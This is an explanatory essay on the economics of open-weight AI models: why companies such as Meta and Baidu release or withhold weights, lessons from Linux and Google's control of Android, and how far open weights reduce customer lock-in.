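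Public efforts to build general language models have done less well. Tan and colleagues say that European countries split their computing among so many national models that none had enough to reach the frontier. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions, is meant to correct this. It has received more than 10 million GPU-hours on four public supercomputers, about a third of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, although the chips differ and newer methods need less computing. So far it has released mostly small reference models, whose quality Tan and colleagues call unremarkable.

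Public money can also keep a finished model available. The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit, uses computing donated from several countries to run Apertus and other public models for free. Tan and colleagues accept that public projects can be slow and that private interests can capture them, but reply that governments have also produced GPS and the internet, and that they could attach conditions to money they already spend on AI. They add that companies such as Meta would benefit too, because cheaper answers make the products built on them more valuable.

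The amount of public money needed depends on whether the aim is a useful model or a leading one. A few million dollars of computing can now train a useful model. The ATOM Project estimated in 2025 that the United States would need several laboratories with at least 10,000 H100-class GPUs each to lead among open models, and that dividing the same chips among many small projects wouldn't work. At $2 per GPU-hour, 10,000 GPUs cost $175 million a year. Many governments could afford that for one laboratory, but they would have to keep paying as the best models improved.

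## Why do companies release models, and what keeps them doing so?

Companies give models away mainly because doing so helps them earn money from something else. Linux also had corporate sponsors with this motive, but none of them owned it, and the project could continue when one lost interest. Most open-weight models have a single sponsor. No licence requires that sponsor to release its next model, so it decides again each time.

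### How giving one product away helps to sell another

Economists call two products complements, as with servers and operating systems, when a lower price for one makes people buy more of the other. Suppose a server costs $7,000, its operating system costs $3,000, and 100 customers a year buy the pair. If the operating system becomes free, the pair costs $7,000 and 160 customers a year buy it. A server maker that earns $2,000 on each machine then makes $320,000 a year instead of $200,000. It could spend almost $120,000 a year improving the free system and still earn more than before. The company that used to sell the operating system loses $300,000 a year in sales.

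The server maker keeps this gain only if customers can't buy an equally good server elsewhere. If five companies sell the same machine, they will undercut one another until most of the gain goes to customers. A sponsor does best when the products used with its own are cheap and few rivals can match what it sells. This complicates the executives' claim that open models spread power. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) warn in *Untangling AI Openness* that technology giants can use openness to entrench their power. Free models could do that by taking income from companies that sell models, without weakening those that sell chips, cloud computing or advertising.

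IBM sold hardware and services that customers needed along with Linux. It also sold its own Unix, so supporting Linux put some of those sales at risk. Wladawsky-Berger (2023), who led IBM's Linux initiative in the early 2000s, says IBM took a leading part in organising the consortium that later became the Linux Foundation. Other companies thus shared the cost, and IBM could not have closed Linux if its plans had changed.

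Nvidia sells chips, which closed models need as much as open ones. It probably prefers a market with many open models because a few large closed developers can bargain hard over prices or design their own chips, as Google does. Thousands of smaller companies running downloaded models mostly have to buy chips already on sale. But an open model also helps Nvidia's competitors. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists optimisations for chips from AMD, Apple and Intel alongside Nvidia's.

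Microsoft can charge customers for running Muse Spark Open on its cloud, whether or not Meta earns anything. But open models also threaten Microsoft's Copilot. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, points out that PC makers could build assistants on Muse Glimmer, a small open model from Meta, without paying for Copilot.

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that openness suited Meta, which earns its money from advertising in consumer apps. He wrote that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could offer on Apple's devices, and he didn't want a competitor to have the same control over Meta's AI. He added that Meta did not sell access to its models, so releasing Llama did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's.

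Meta could have freed itself from rivals' models by training its own and keeping the weights private. Zuckerberg replied that if only Meta used Llama, nobody else would build tools for it, and it would fare no better than the closed versions of Unix. Patience describes a newer form of the Apple problem. An assistant that works all day needs access to a user's files, calendar and screen, which Apple and Google give to their own software and withhold from other companies' apps. Open weights can run on computers where developers can get that access. Meta also doesn't have to pay for answers computed on a user's own machine. However, downloading a model doesn't bring anyone into WhatsApp, so the benefit to Meta's apps is indirect.

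### When a release pays

These considerations fit into a simple inequality. A sponsor gains by releasing a model's weights if

*G* + *I* > *S* + *L*

*G* is the gain to the sponsor's other business, and *I* is the value of not depending on rivals. *S* is the profit the sponsor loses on model sales, and *L* is its expected liability, the cost of any harm it might have to answer for multiplied by the probability of that harm. For example, a 2 per cent chance of a $5 billion loss makes *L* $100 million. The cost of training is left out because the sponsor has already spent it, as Patience notes, but it counts again when the sponsor decides whether to train another model.

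The figures in the table are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

| Model and circumstances | *G* | *I* | *S* | *L* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model; company sells no access | 300 | 200 | 0 | 100 | 500 > 100: release |
| Best model; company sells access | 300 | 200 | 600 | 100 | 500 < 700: keep closed |
| Strong model; company sells access, but the licence makes large hosts pay | 280 | 180 | 250 | 100 | 460 > 350: release |
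| Small model; company sells access to a better one | 120 | 80 | 20 | 30 | 200 > 50: release |

The first and second rows differ only in how the sponsor earns money. If the sponsor sells access to a model and also releases the weights, other companies can download them and offer the same model to its customers at a lower price. The sponsor can still release a weaker model, or use a more restrictive licence.

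Developers that sell access do write such licences. Willison (2026) quotes the terms of Moonshot's Kimi K3, under which a company that hosts models for others and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Under the previous generation's licence, large users only had to display the model's name. Mistral's Devstral 2 licence goes further than K3's and gives no rights to companies with revenue above $20 million a month. When Moonshot published the K3 weights in July 2026, seven hosts were already offering the model, most of them at Moonshot's price. This suggests that a developer can release weights without starting a price war, though the shared price may just reflect the cost of running so large a model.

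### Meta's changes of policy

Meta first retreated from open release in July 2025, a year before it sold access to any model. Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, notes that he had allowed for this in 2024, when he said that a large change in models' capabilities might make them unsafe to release. By his own account, the retreat was due to higher expected liability rather than lost sales.

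In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described as proprietary and a clean break from Llama. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models. On 9 July Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and, according to Quartz (2026), charged businesses for access to one of its models for the first time. It charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, which Zuckerberg put at about a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models. *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that one comparable OpenAI model cost less to run, but that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue. Meta can make the complement cheap by lowering its price instead of releasing weights, so a company with its motives doesn't have to choose openness.

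Muse Spark 1.2 followed on 5 August, again with closed weights. Five days later, along with Zuckerberg's essay on AI, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer and promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Patience thinks a reversal within a working week looks more like a reaction than a strategy. He mentions the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025 and the large share of downloads that Chinese developers had taken since. Nolan (2026) suggests in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'* that Meta wanted to regain momentum and have a political argument for government support.

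Meta took nine weeks to keep the promise. On 15 October it published the weights as Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2. The model has 816 billion weights and can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Meta gave it extra safety training before the release, so it differs slightly from the model customers had been using through the company's service. Many developers may use it for free, but its licence includes commercial terms. Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights, comes under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without such limits.

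Meta had meanwhile launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, without releasing its weights. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that, for security and performance reasons, the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology. Kitson also links the October release to European law, which exempts some open-source models from documentation duties. But the exemption covers only truly open-source models that pose no systemic risk, so it explains Muse Glimmer better than it explains a large model with commercial terms.

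Meta's three models match the last three kinds in the invented table. Meta keeps the best one closed, attaches commercial terms to a strong one and gives the small one away. This is only weak evidence for the inequality, because nobody outside Meta knows the real figures and one could choose numbers to fit almost any decision. A better test would be a case that is unlikely under the inequality, such as Meta releasing Muse Wonder under Apache 2.0 while selling access to it.

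The plan in Zuckerberg's August essay also makes future releases more expensive for Meta. Alongside Meta's free assistants, he plans to auction extra computing power to users. If many people pay, a company that hosts the same weights could take some of that income. Zuckerberg can no longer argue, as he did in 2024, that Meta has no such sales to lose. Patience adds that Meta expects to invest at least $130 billion in 2026 and that its second-quarter free cash flow fell 91 per cent from a year earlier. Shareholders may become less willing to accept products that earn nothing directly.

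Meta also gets no data about how people use its models when they run downloaded copies on their own computers. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* describes a cheaper tier of the paid service, on which Meta may train future models on customers' prompts and the model's answers. A customer who sends a million tokens and receives a million pays $5.50 on the standard tier and $0.30 on the cheaper one, so Meta gives up $5.20 for the right to train on that exchange.

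### Why Baidu changed its mind

Baidu moved in the opposite direction. In February 2025, ten months after Robin Li told his staff that closed models were better, the company announced that it would open-source its best model, Ernie 4.5, and it later did. According to Li Dan (2025), in *Baidu Says to Open-Source Best Model Ernie 4.5*, Robin Li told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that people try an open model out of curiosity, which greatly helps adoption. His earlier objection that outsiders don't help to develop such models still stands.

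Baidu already sold access to Ernie, so releasing the model could reduce those sales. But DeepSeek was giving away a strong competitor, so Baidu was likely to lose some of them anyway. Baidu could also earn money from a free model through its cloud business, because customers pay for the computing they use to run it. In the last quarter of 2024, its cloud revenue grew by 26 per cent while its advertising revenue fell by 7 per cent.

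Baidu's case suggests that releases can spread from one developer to the next. When one company gives a good model away, its competitors have less to lose by giving theirs away. Closures can spread too. If the strongest open developers closed their next models, each of the remaining ones could earn more by selling access and would have more reason to close its own.

### What binds a sponsor

Linux is hard to close because contributors keep the copyright in what they write, so thousands of people and companies own parts of the kernel. Because of copyleft, anyone who wanted to sell a closed version would have to get permission from all of them or replace their code. Copyleft doesn't require IBM to keep contributing, but if IBM stopped, the other contributors would still have all the code and could keep improving it.

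A company that owns all the rights to an open program has more freedom to change its licence. The owners of the database Redis and the search engine Elasticsearch moved new versions to restrictive licences. Amazon and others then developed forks from the last open versions, and Willison records that both owners later returned to an open-source licence. The forks gave users an alternative, which probably put pressure on the owners.

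Model developers face less of this pressure. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* covers that version by name and contains no promise about its successors. It also requires the largest technology companies, those with more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model, to request a separate licence. When Meta kept Muse Spark closed, Llama's users still had their weights and could go on fine-tuning them, but they could not produce an equivalent of Muse Spark from those weights without paying for much more training. A fork of a model therefore preserves what its users have, but it threatens the sponsor much less than a fork of Redis does.

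Zuckerberg's August essay gives Meta's independent directors the power to approve safety criteria for releases and to check whether each model meets them. Patience thinks this may reassure businesses that worry about Meta's changes of policy, because an institution would decide instead of one executive. The directors could block a release that Zuckerberg wanted, but nothing in the essay lets them require a release, so the arrangement offers little protection to a company that has built its products on Muse Spark Open and needs a successor.

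### Do companies want to compete on models?

InfoWorld's *How much will openness matter to AI?* offers a different explanation of why Linux lasted. It argues that open source succeeds when a technology becomes infrastructure that everyone needs and nobody wants to compete on. Google, Facebook and Amazon did not need a better kernel than one another's, so they shared the cost of maintaining Linux and competed on search, social networks and cloud services.

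This argument explains why companies kept paying for Linux better than it explains how Linux displaced Unix. In the 1990s the Unix makers competed on their operating systems, and Linux had won a quarter of server shipments before the large web companies became important sponsors. Linux itself helped make the operating system not worth competing on. An optimist could therefore reply that open models will do the same to closed ones. Platform Engineering quotes Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, saying that AI is having its Linux moment now.

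Frontier models don't currently fit InfoWorld's description. OpenAI and Anthropic depend largely on selling access to them, and Zuckerberg himself considers a two-month lead extremely valuable. A company with that view has little reason to pay to develop a model that its competitors get on the same day. This could change if the best models became so alike that customers stopped paying extra for any of them.

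The Linux analogy fits the software that runs models much better than it fits the models themselves. Red Hat, a Linux company that IBM owns, develops llm-d with IBM, Google, Nvidia, the cloud company CoreWeave and others. The program spreads the work of answering requests across many kinds of hardware. Google and Nvidia compete in AI chips, but neither is likely to win customers by having a private version, and both gain if the program works well on their chips. Meta likewise handed PyTorch, its widely used software for building and training models, to the Linux Foundation in 2022.

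Small models are somewhere in between. Patience expects Muse Glimmer to do routine work such as sorting and summarising text, where models are already close to a commodity. Yet Meta tested it against two open models of almost the same size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. All three companies had paid to train their own model for much the same jobs, whereas the companies that depend on Linux jointly maintain one kernel.

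## How does Google control Android although its code is open?

LeCun counts almost every phone except the iPhone as a success for open-source software, and he is right about the kernel and much of the system above it, which anyone may copy. But a company that wants to sell an ordinary Android phone outside China also needs apps, programming interfaces and a brand name that only Google can license, and Google attaches conditions to the licenses.

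### What Google publishes and what it licenses

| Part of Android | Who may use it | What Google decides |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Anyone, under the GPL | What to change in its own version, whose source code it must publish |
| AOSP | Anyone, under the Apache 2.0 licence | What goes into each version and when the code appears |
| Compatibility rules and tests | Anyone, free of charge | What counts as a compatible device |
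| The Android name | Makers of compatible devices | Who may put it on a product |
| Google Mobile Services | Makers of compatible devices that sign a contract | Which makers get a licence, and on what terms |

The Apache licence has no copyleft. Android Authority's *Google will develop the Android OS fully in private* (2025) explains that companies can therefore distribute their own versions of AOSP without paying a fee or publishing their changes, as Samsung does with One UI. The same freedom would let Google keep its next version private. Google says it will keep publishing AOSP, but the Apache licence doesn't require it to, whereas the GPL requires Google to publish its changes to the kernel.

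The compatibility rules list what a device must have. Every phone must have a camera, for example, so a developer can write a photo app without checking whether each model has one. Google argues in the Android Open Source Project's *Android Compatibility program overview* that everyone benefits, because apps attract buyers and a large number of buyers attracts developers. Google consults phone makers about the rules but writes them itself.

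Anyone can build any kind of device from Android's source code, and compatibility is voluntary, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Compatibility Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. But only a compatible device can carry the Android name or the Play Store, and its maker still has to apply to Google for a licence. Google also uses the licence to retire old versions. It can't stop a company from launching a phone with obsolete code, so it refuses to license the Play Store for that phone.

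Besides the apps users see, Google Mobile Services includes interfaces that, according to Android Authority, let other companies' apps find a phone's precise location or send a video to a television. For example, a taxi app that uses Google's location interface can't find its passenger on a phone without Google Mobile Services until the developer adapts it to another supplier's interface. Few developers will bother if the phone has few users. The open part of Android also became less sufficient over time. According to the *Judgment of the Court* (2026) from the Court of Justice of the European Union, Google did not dispute that its private interfaces drew further ahead of the public source code between 2011 and 2018.

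### Why Google wanted a free phone system

Google earned most of its money from its search engine, which people used mainly on desktop computers. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018) says that Google saw early on that people would move to phones, and that it bought Android's original developer in 2005 so that they would keep using Google Search there. If another company had controlled the phones' operating system, it could have favoured a different search engine or charged Google for placement.

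Google's own explanation was more general. In an early statement, the Android Open Source Project said that Google had learned from launching its own mobile apps and wanted phone makers, network operators and developers to always have an open platform. The two explanations are compatible, because a platform that no rival can close protects both Google Search and other companies' apps. Zuckerberg gave a similar reason for releasing Llama when he complained about Apple's rules.

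Giving Android away made phone makers more likely to adopt it, but the code alone did not require them to include Google Search. A maker could have taken the open-source code (AOSP), added Microsoft's Bing and kept any money Microsoft offered. Google used contracts to prevent this.

### The contracts with phone makers

In July 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over three kinds of contract terms. It found that Google had more than 95 per cent of the market outside China for phone operating systems that manufacturers can license, and that it had used this position to protect its search engine. The Commission did not object to the open-source code or to Android itself.

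Google licensed the Play Store to device makers only in a bundle with its search app and, from August 2012, its Chrome browser. Makers could hardly refuse, since the Play Store accounted for more than 90 per cent of app downloads on Android devices and users couldn't lawfully install it themselves. Makers could still add rival search apps alongside Google's.

The Commission's evidence that pre-installation mattered included a comparison from 2016. On Android devices, which came with Google Search, people made more than 95 per cent of their searches with Google. On Windows phones, which came with Bing, they made less than 25 per cent with Google. People who bought Windows phones may have liked Microsoft's products more than other people did, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the default, but taste alone probably doesn't explain a difference of more than 70 percentage points.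 The judges didn't require the Commission to separate the effect of pre-installation from that of quality, and held that Google had not shown that quality or preference alone explained what users did.

Google also restricted forks through what it called anti-fragmentation agreements. A maker that wanted the Play Store on any of its phones had to promise not to sell even one device with a version of Android that Google had not approved. Suppose a company earns $200 million a year from phones with the Play Store and expects to earn $10 million from a tablet that runs a fork. Selling the tablet would put the $200 million at risk.

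Google said it was protecting users and developers from many incompatible versions of Android. The Commission accepted that Google could set standards for devices that carried its own apps, but objected to Google imposing them on devices without those apps. It also found no credible evidence that forks would suffer technical failures. The General Court, which heard Google's first challenge, concluded from Google's internal documents that the company had meant to deprive incompatible forks of a market.

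Google also shared advertising revenue with some makers and network operators if they pre-installed no rival search service on an agreed range of devices. For example, a maker might sell 10 million phones a year and receive $3 from Google for each. If it put a rival's search app on 1 million of them, it would lose the whole $30 million. The rival would have to pay the maker $30 for each of those 1 million phones to make up the loss. If Google withheld payment only for those phones, the rival would have to pay only $3 for each.

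The General Court annulled this part of the decision in September 2022. It found that the Commission had overstated how much of the market the payments covered and had made four errors in testing whether an equally efficient rival could have matched them. It cut the fine by about 5 per cent, to €4.125 billion, but still took the payments into account when judging the bundle. Between 2011 and 2016, revenue-sharing agreements of various kinds covered more than half of the Google Android devices sold in the European Economic Area, so makers' right to add a rival search app to those devices had little practical value.

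Google appealed again, in case C-738/22 P, but the CJEU announced on 2 July 2026 that it had dismissed the appeal and confirmed the reduced fine (*Google Android*, 2026). Google cannot appeal further, and it maintains that Android offers choice (Horne, 2026, *Google loses final fight over $4.7 billion Android antitrust fine*).

Google argued that the bundle paid for Android, because revenue from Search and Chrome let it give the system away. The Commission replied that Google earned billions of dollars a year from the Play Store alone, and would still have earned a good deal from search advertising without the restrictions. The General Court held that Google had not proved its case. Google had to stop the practices within 90 days of the 2018 decision, but some had already lasted more than seven years, and a fine could not give rivals the users they might have won in that time.

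### What a fork keeps and what it must replace

Amazon built its Fire OS from Android's public code (AOSP), which gave it a working kernel, an app framework and drivers for common hardware. But the code didn't include the Play Store or Google's APIs. App Developer Magazine says Amazon had to create its own store, APIs and developer programme. Apps that used only AOSP's functions could move to Fire OS easily, while apps that relied on Google's maps or notifications needed changes.

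Amazon also wanted other companies to make Fire OS devices. Six of the largest phone makers refused, telling Amazon that this would clearly breach their agreements with Google. The General Court accepted that Fire OS may also have failed commercially for other reasons. Those Google put forward included the lack of the Play Store, which Google itself withheld. Amazon still had a reason to keep paying for the fork, because it could sell tablets under its own brand and use them to sell books, films and goods.

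Huawei was forced out of Google's system in May 2019, when the American government restricted exports to the company and Google could no longer license its services for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use AOSP because the code was already public, but it had to promote its own app store, AppGallery, and replace Google's interfaces. Many buyers outside China chose other brands because they wanted the Google apps. Huawei later developed HarmonyOS, whose newest versions no longer use Android's code or run Android apps directly. Huawei had time to build this alternative because of AOSP's open licence, though only a company of its size could have paid for it.

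Android phones can work without Google Mobile Services, as they do in mainland China. Google doesn't operate the Play Store there, so Xiaomi, Oppo, vivo and others run their own stores, and Chinese companies provide maps, payments and messaging. Chinese buyers who choose a phone without Google's apps don't give up anything that a competing Android phone would offer. The same manufacturers license Google Mobile Services for the phones they sell in Europe because buyers there would otherwise miss apps that competing phones have.

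Volunteers also maintain forks, such as LineageOS, which people can install on phones they already own. Its developers don't have to persuade a manufacturer or build a rival to the Play Store for millions of customers, but they still depend on Google for new source code, and Google has changed how it releases that code.

### Google's changes since 2025

Before March 2025, Google developed most of Android privately but worked on some parts, including the Bluetooth software, in public. It then moved all development into private copies of the code. Engineers had been spending time reconciling the public and private versions. In one case, adding an accessibility setting to the end of a list caused a conflict that someone had to resolve by hand, because the list had different lengths in the two versions.

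Companies that license Google Mobile Services can now also see the code for the open part of Android while it is still private, but everyone else has to wait for a release. Outsiders can still submit patches, though Android Authority warns that they may be working from code that is weeks behind Google's.

Since 2026, Google has published new Android source code only in the second and fourth quarters of each year. Before that, it published code for all four quarterly updates, usually within days of sending an update to its own Pixel phones, according to Android Authority's *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year* (2026). heise online's *Android* reports that the code for a September 2025 update had already appeared two months late. Google says that fewer releases will be simpler to manage and more stable, and it still publishes security patches every month. These changes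 matter little to most app developers. People who maintain forks will wait longer for some features, but they usually build on finished releases.

Developer verification affects more people. Android users have always been able to sideload apps, which means installing them from outside an app store. Google now requires developers to verify their identity and register their apps before people can install them in the normal way on certified devices, which are those that come with Google's services. F-Droid, a catalogue of free and open-source apps, estimates that these make up more than 95 per cent of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

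The requirement took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from seven participating stores, including Google Play and stores run by Samsung, Xiaomi and other phone makers. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google will start extending the requirement to every country in January 2027 and, over several months, to every source of apps.

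Google's reason for checking developers' identities is security. Google says in *Android developer verification* (2026) that it found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play, and that anonymity lets people who spread malware come back under new names. This is a strong argument for acting against sideloaded malware, but the figure doesn't show how much of it identity checks would stop, and a criminal may be able to register with a stolen identity.

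Google has left ways around the check. Developers can still install apps from a computer with a programming tool called adb. Other users can go through an "advanced flow", in which they change a setting, confirm their identity, restart the phone and wait 24 hours (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). After that they can allow unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely. Google says the delay is meant to disrupt scams in which a caller pressures someone into installing a malicious app. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government identification.

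Users can opt out through the advanced flow, although the campaign Keep Android Open says there will be no opt-out. Its objection is stronger for developers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, gives the example of a developer whose app helps dissidents avoid surveillance. To reach ordinary users, the developer must trust Google not to give their name to a government. An account limited to 50 devices doesn't help them, and the alternative is for each user to go through the 24-hour process. The Free Software Foundation and the Chaos Computer Club are among the signatories of an open letter against the scheme, according to heise online.

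EFF also fears that Google could use registration to protect its app store, because Google would learn who is developing which apps and how they distribute them. Google says registered apps already account for more than 99 per cent of installations. Most people will therefore notice no change, but the unregistered apps probably include many of the volunteer-made apps that critics worry about.

Android's open licence doesn't prevent any of this. Google checks registrations through a system service that it installs on most Android devices. A manufacturer can avoid the check by selling a phone without Google's services, but it would then lose the Play Store, as Amazon did.

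### Who gained from Android's openness?

Android has also helped other companies, despite Google's control. It saves a new phone maker from having to write an operating system and persuade developers to support it, whereas Apple doesn't license its system to other manufacturers. The Commission acknowledged in court that Android had increased opportunities for Google's competitors. HMD, which made Nokia phones, Gigaset, a small German manufacturer, and the browser company Opera all intervened in the case on Google's side. They presumably thought they were better off with Google's terms than without Android.

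Executives who cite Android as evidence for open AI usually promise both more competition and less concentrated power. Android gave phone buyers a wide choice of manufacturers, but most of those manufacturers relied on Google for the main app store and the default search engine.

### Which part of AI could play the role of Google Mobile Services?

In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argue that even the most open AI systems don't by themselves make the industry less concentrated, because a few large companies still dominate the computing power, data, skilled labour and development software needed to build and run them. With Android, Google instead controlled what phone makers needed to sell a finished phone, so it didn't need to control the chips or factories they used.

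An AI company would have the same kind of control only if customers depended on something it supplied, had no good substitute, and would lose it if they broke the company's rules. Chips come close to meeting the first two conditions, and Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, makes it expensive to move some work to another company's hardware. But Nvidia profits from selling chips whichever model its customers run, so it has little reason to punish them for using a fork. Governments are more likely than Nvidia to withhold chips, as the United States has done through export controls.

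Several large companies and many smaller ones compete to run the same weights, so no single host is as hard to avoid as the Play Store. Hosts still have some power over customers, because cloud companies can make a model easy to buy and a hospital may use only a host that has passed its security checks. But the model's developer may have more power over the hosts. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 already requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement. A developer could use such an agreement to restrict what hosts do with rival or modified models, as Google's contracts restricted Android forks.

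Hosted tools are more like Google's private interfaces. Suppose a travel company builds an assistant with an open-weight model and uses the developer's own services for web search, memory of past customers and payments. If the company moves the weights to another host, it has to replace those services and test whether the model works as well with the new ones. It can usually find replacements today because many companies sell search and payment services. The developer would gain much more control if it trained its models to work best with its own tools and kept improving those tools while changing little in the released weights.

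The software that turns a model into an agent is harder to use for this kind of control when it is open, as OpenClaw is, and can work with models from different companies. Its maintainers might still control a popular directory of add-ons, or allow only approved versions to use the project's name. Google keeps the Android name off incompatible forks, whereas Meta's Llama 3.2 licence requires people who distribute a fine-tuned version to put "Llama" at the start of its name. This advertises Llama but doesn't stop anyone from selling an incompatible version.

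The closest parallel is the choice of default assistant on a phone, because the companies that control phones already control that choice. A manufacturer can add an assistant based on an open-weight model to an Android phone, and Samsung has long offered its own assistant. But an assistant may need to read messages, use other apps and answer when the user presses a button, and how well it can do these things depends partly on Google's rules for compatible devices. Google also has its own assistant, Gemini, to promote. The evidence on search suggests that many people would stay with whichever assistant came with the phone. Open weights would let a manufacturer build a competing assistant, but they wouldn't guarantee it the same access to the phone as Gemini.

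The comparison with Android is weakest for models that are useful without other companies' products. Most people wouldn't buy a phone without their usual apps, but a hospital doesn't need many add-ons or a place in an app store to use a model that summarises notes, and it can offer the model to its doctors through a web page. Forks of models therefore face a smaller obstacle than Fire OS did, at least for tasks like this one. The obstacle would grow if people began to expect assistants to book trains, move money and order goods. If railways, banks and shops then supported only two or three assistants, a country's own model could be unable to do these tasks, even if it was excellent in other ways.

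## Do open weights prevent lock-in, and is AI following the path of Linux?

Open weights protect customers well when a supplier raises its price or withdraws a model. They help less when a customer has built software around one model's behavior, and they hardly affect dependence on chip makers. In 2026, open-weight models gained volume much faster than revenue on the services that publish such figures. Linux followed the same pattern on servers, but closed AI models still have a lead that many customers pay for.

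### Five kinds of lock-in

| Cause of lock-in | What downloadable weights change | What they leave |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier raises its price | Customers can take the same model to another host | Every host has to pay for chips |
| The supplier withdraws or alters the model | Anyone with a copy can keep using it | The copy falls behind newer models |
| The supplier holds the customer's data | Customers who run the model themselves keep their data | A host can hold data too |
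| The customer's software suits one model | The customer can choose when to change models | A new model still needs testing and new prompts |
| The customer depends on one cloud or chip maker | Customers can choose among clouds | Most clouds buy chips from the same few makers |

DeepSeek tested the first kind on 16 August 2026, when it raised its list price for output by 2.3 to 4.6 times. Mozilla describes this as the first such rise for an open model. Customers could take the same weights elsewhere, so DeepSeek could not charge much more than other hosts for long. But if the old price was below cost, other hosts would have had no reason to offer it.

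Customers of a closed model lost access to it in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 three days after its release. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a stricter safety filter. The new filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and blocked requests go to an older model. People who had downloaded an equivalent model could have avoided the interruption and the new filter, but they would also have gone without the protection the filter was meant to provide.

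A supplier may also hold a customer's uploaded documents, fine-tuning examples and records of past conversations. For both open-weight and closed models, the contract determines whether the supplier must hand these over in a usable form.

Building software around one model can lock a customer in, which is easy to overlook because switching models looks like a small technical change. Vercel runs a gateway through which customers' software can reach models from many developers. In *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), Vercel says that changing models takes one line, "so nothing locks a customer in". That line determines which model receives the requests, but customers may still need to rewrite prompts that suited the old model and check the new one's answers.

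Vercel's customers do switch models often, though. Among the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July 2026, three in five changed at least a quarter of their model mix. Companies that expect to switch are more likely to choose a gateway, so other companies probably switch less. The gateway also makes it easy to switch between two closed models, so much of this freedom comes from a common interface rather than from open weights.

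### What one company must do to switch

Suppose an insurer uses a closed model to read 500,000 claim letters a month and draft replies. Each letter and its reply use 4,000 tokens, or 24 billion tokens a year in total. At $8 per million tokens, the insurer pays $192,000 a year. A company that hosts an open-weight model offers to do the same work at $1 per million, or $24,000 a year. Before it can move, the insurer has work to do, with invented costs:

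| Task | What it includes | One-off cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retest | Accuracy on 2,000 old letters, some in other languages; wrongful refusals; hostile instructions hidden in letters; speed on busy days | $45,000 |
| Rewrite | Prompts; the code that extracts dates and amounts from answers; links to the claims database; fine-tuning on the insurer's own examples | $55,000 |
| Buy | A hosting contract, a security review and monitoring software | $20,000 |

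The insurer also pays $30,000 a year for somebody to maintain the new system. After that expense, it saves $138,000 a year, so the move pays for itself in about ten months. A smaller insurer with a tenth as many letters would save only $16,800 a year on tokens, which wouldn't cover the maintenance, so it would stay with the closed model even though a much cheaper one existed.

Running the model on its own server would give the large insurer the most independence. But at the earlier estimate of $140,000 a year for a rented eight-chip server, the insurer would save only $22,000 a year and need more than five years to recover the cost of moving.

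The insurer could leave the new host much more easily later because, like the hospital in the earlier example, it could take its fine-tuned weights with it. It might need only a new contract and a short test, which still matters because hosts don't always run the same model equally well. If the insurer wanted a different open-weight model, it would have to repeat most of the retesting and rewriting.

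Developers reported similar obstacles in Mozilla's survey, where 27 per cent named the cost of computing as a challenge with open models, 24 per cent maintenance and 23 per cent deployment. Only 17 per cent said the models weren't good enough. Developers got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and those who had given up on open models mostly cited operational problems rather than cost.

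### How far behind are open models?

According to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of model ability on 1 September 2026, and open-weight models held the next four. The best open-weight model scored three points below the leader and cost 60 per cent as much. Developers of both kinds of model have released newer ones since then.

The research group Epoch AI measures how long ago closed models reached the level of the current best open-weight model. In May 2026, it estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January. The difference was 8 points on its index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

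The lag is longer on some tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cyber abilities in October 2026. In September the lag was about seven months on a furniture-assembly reasoning test. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't practise on, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it notes that private testers often use outside hosts, which may run open models badly and make the gap look larger than it is.

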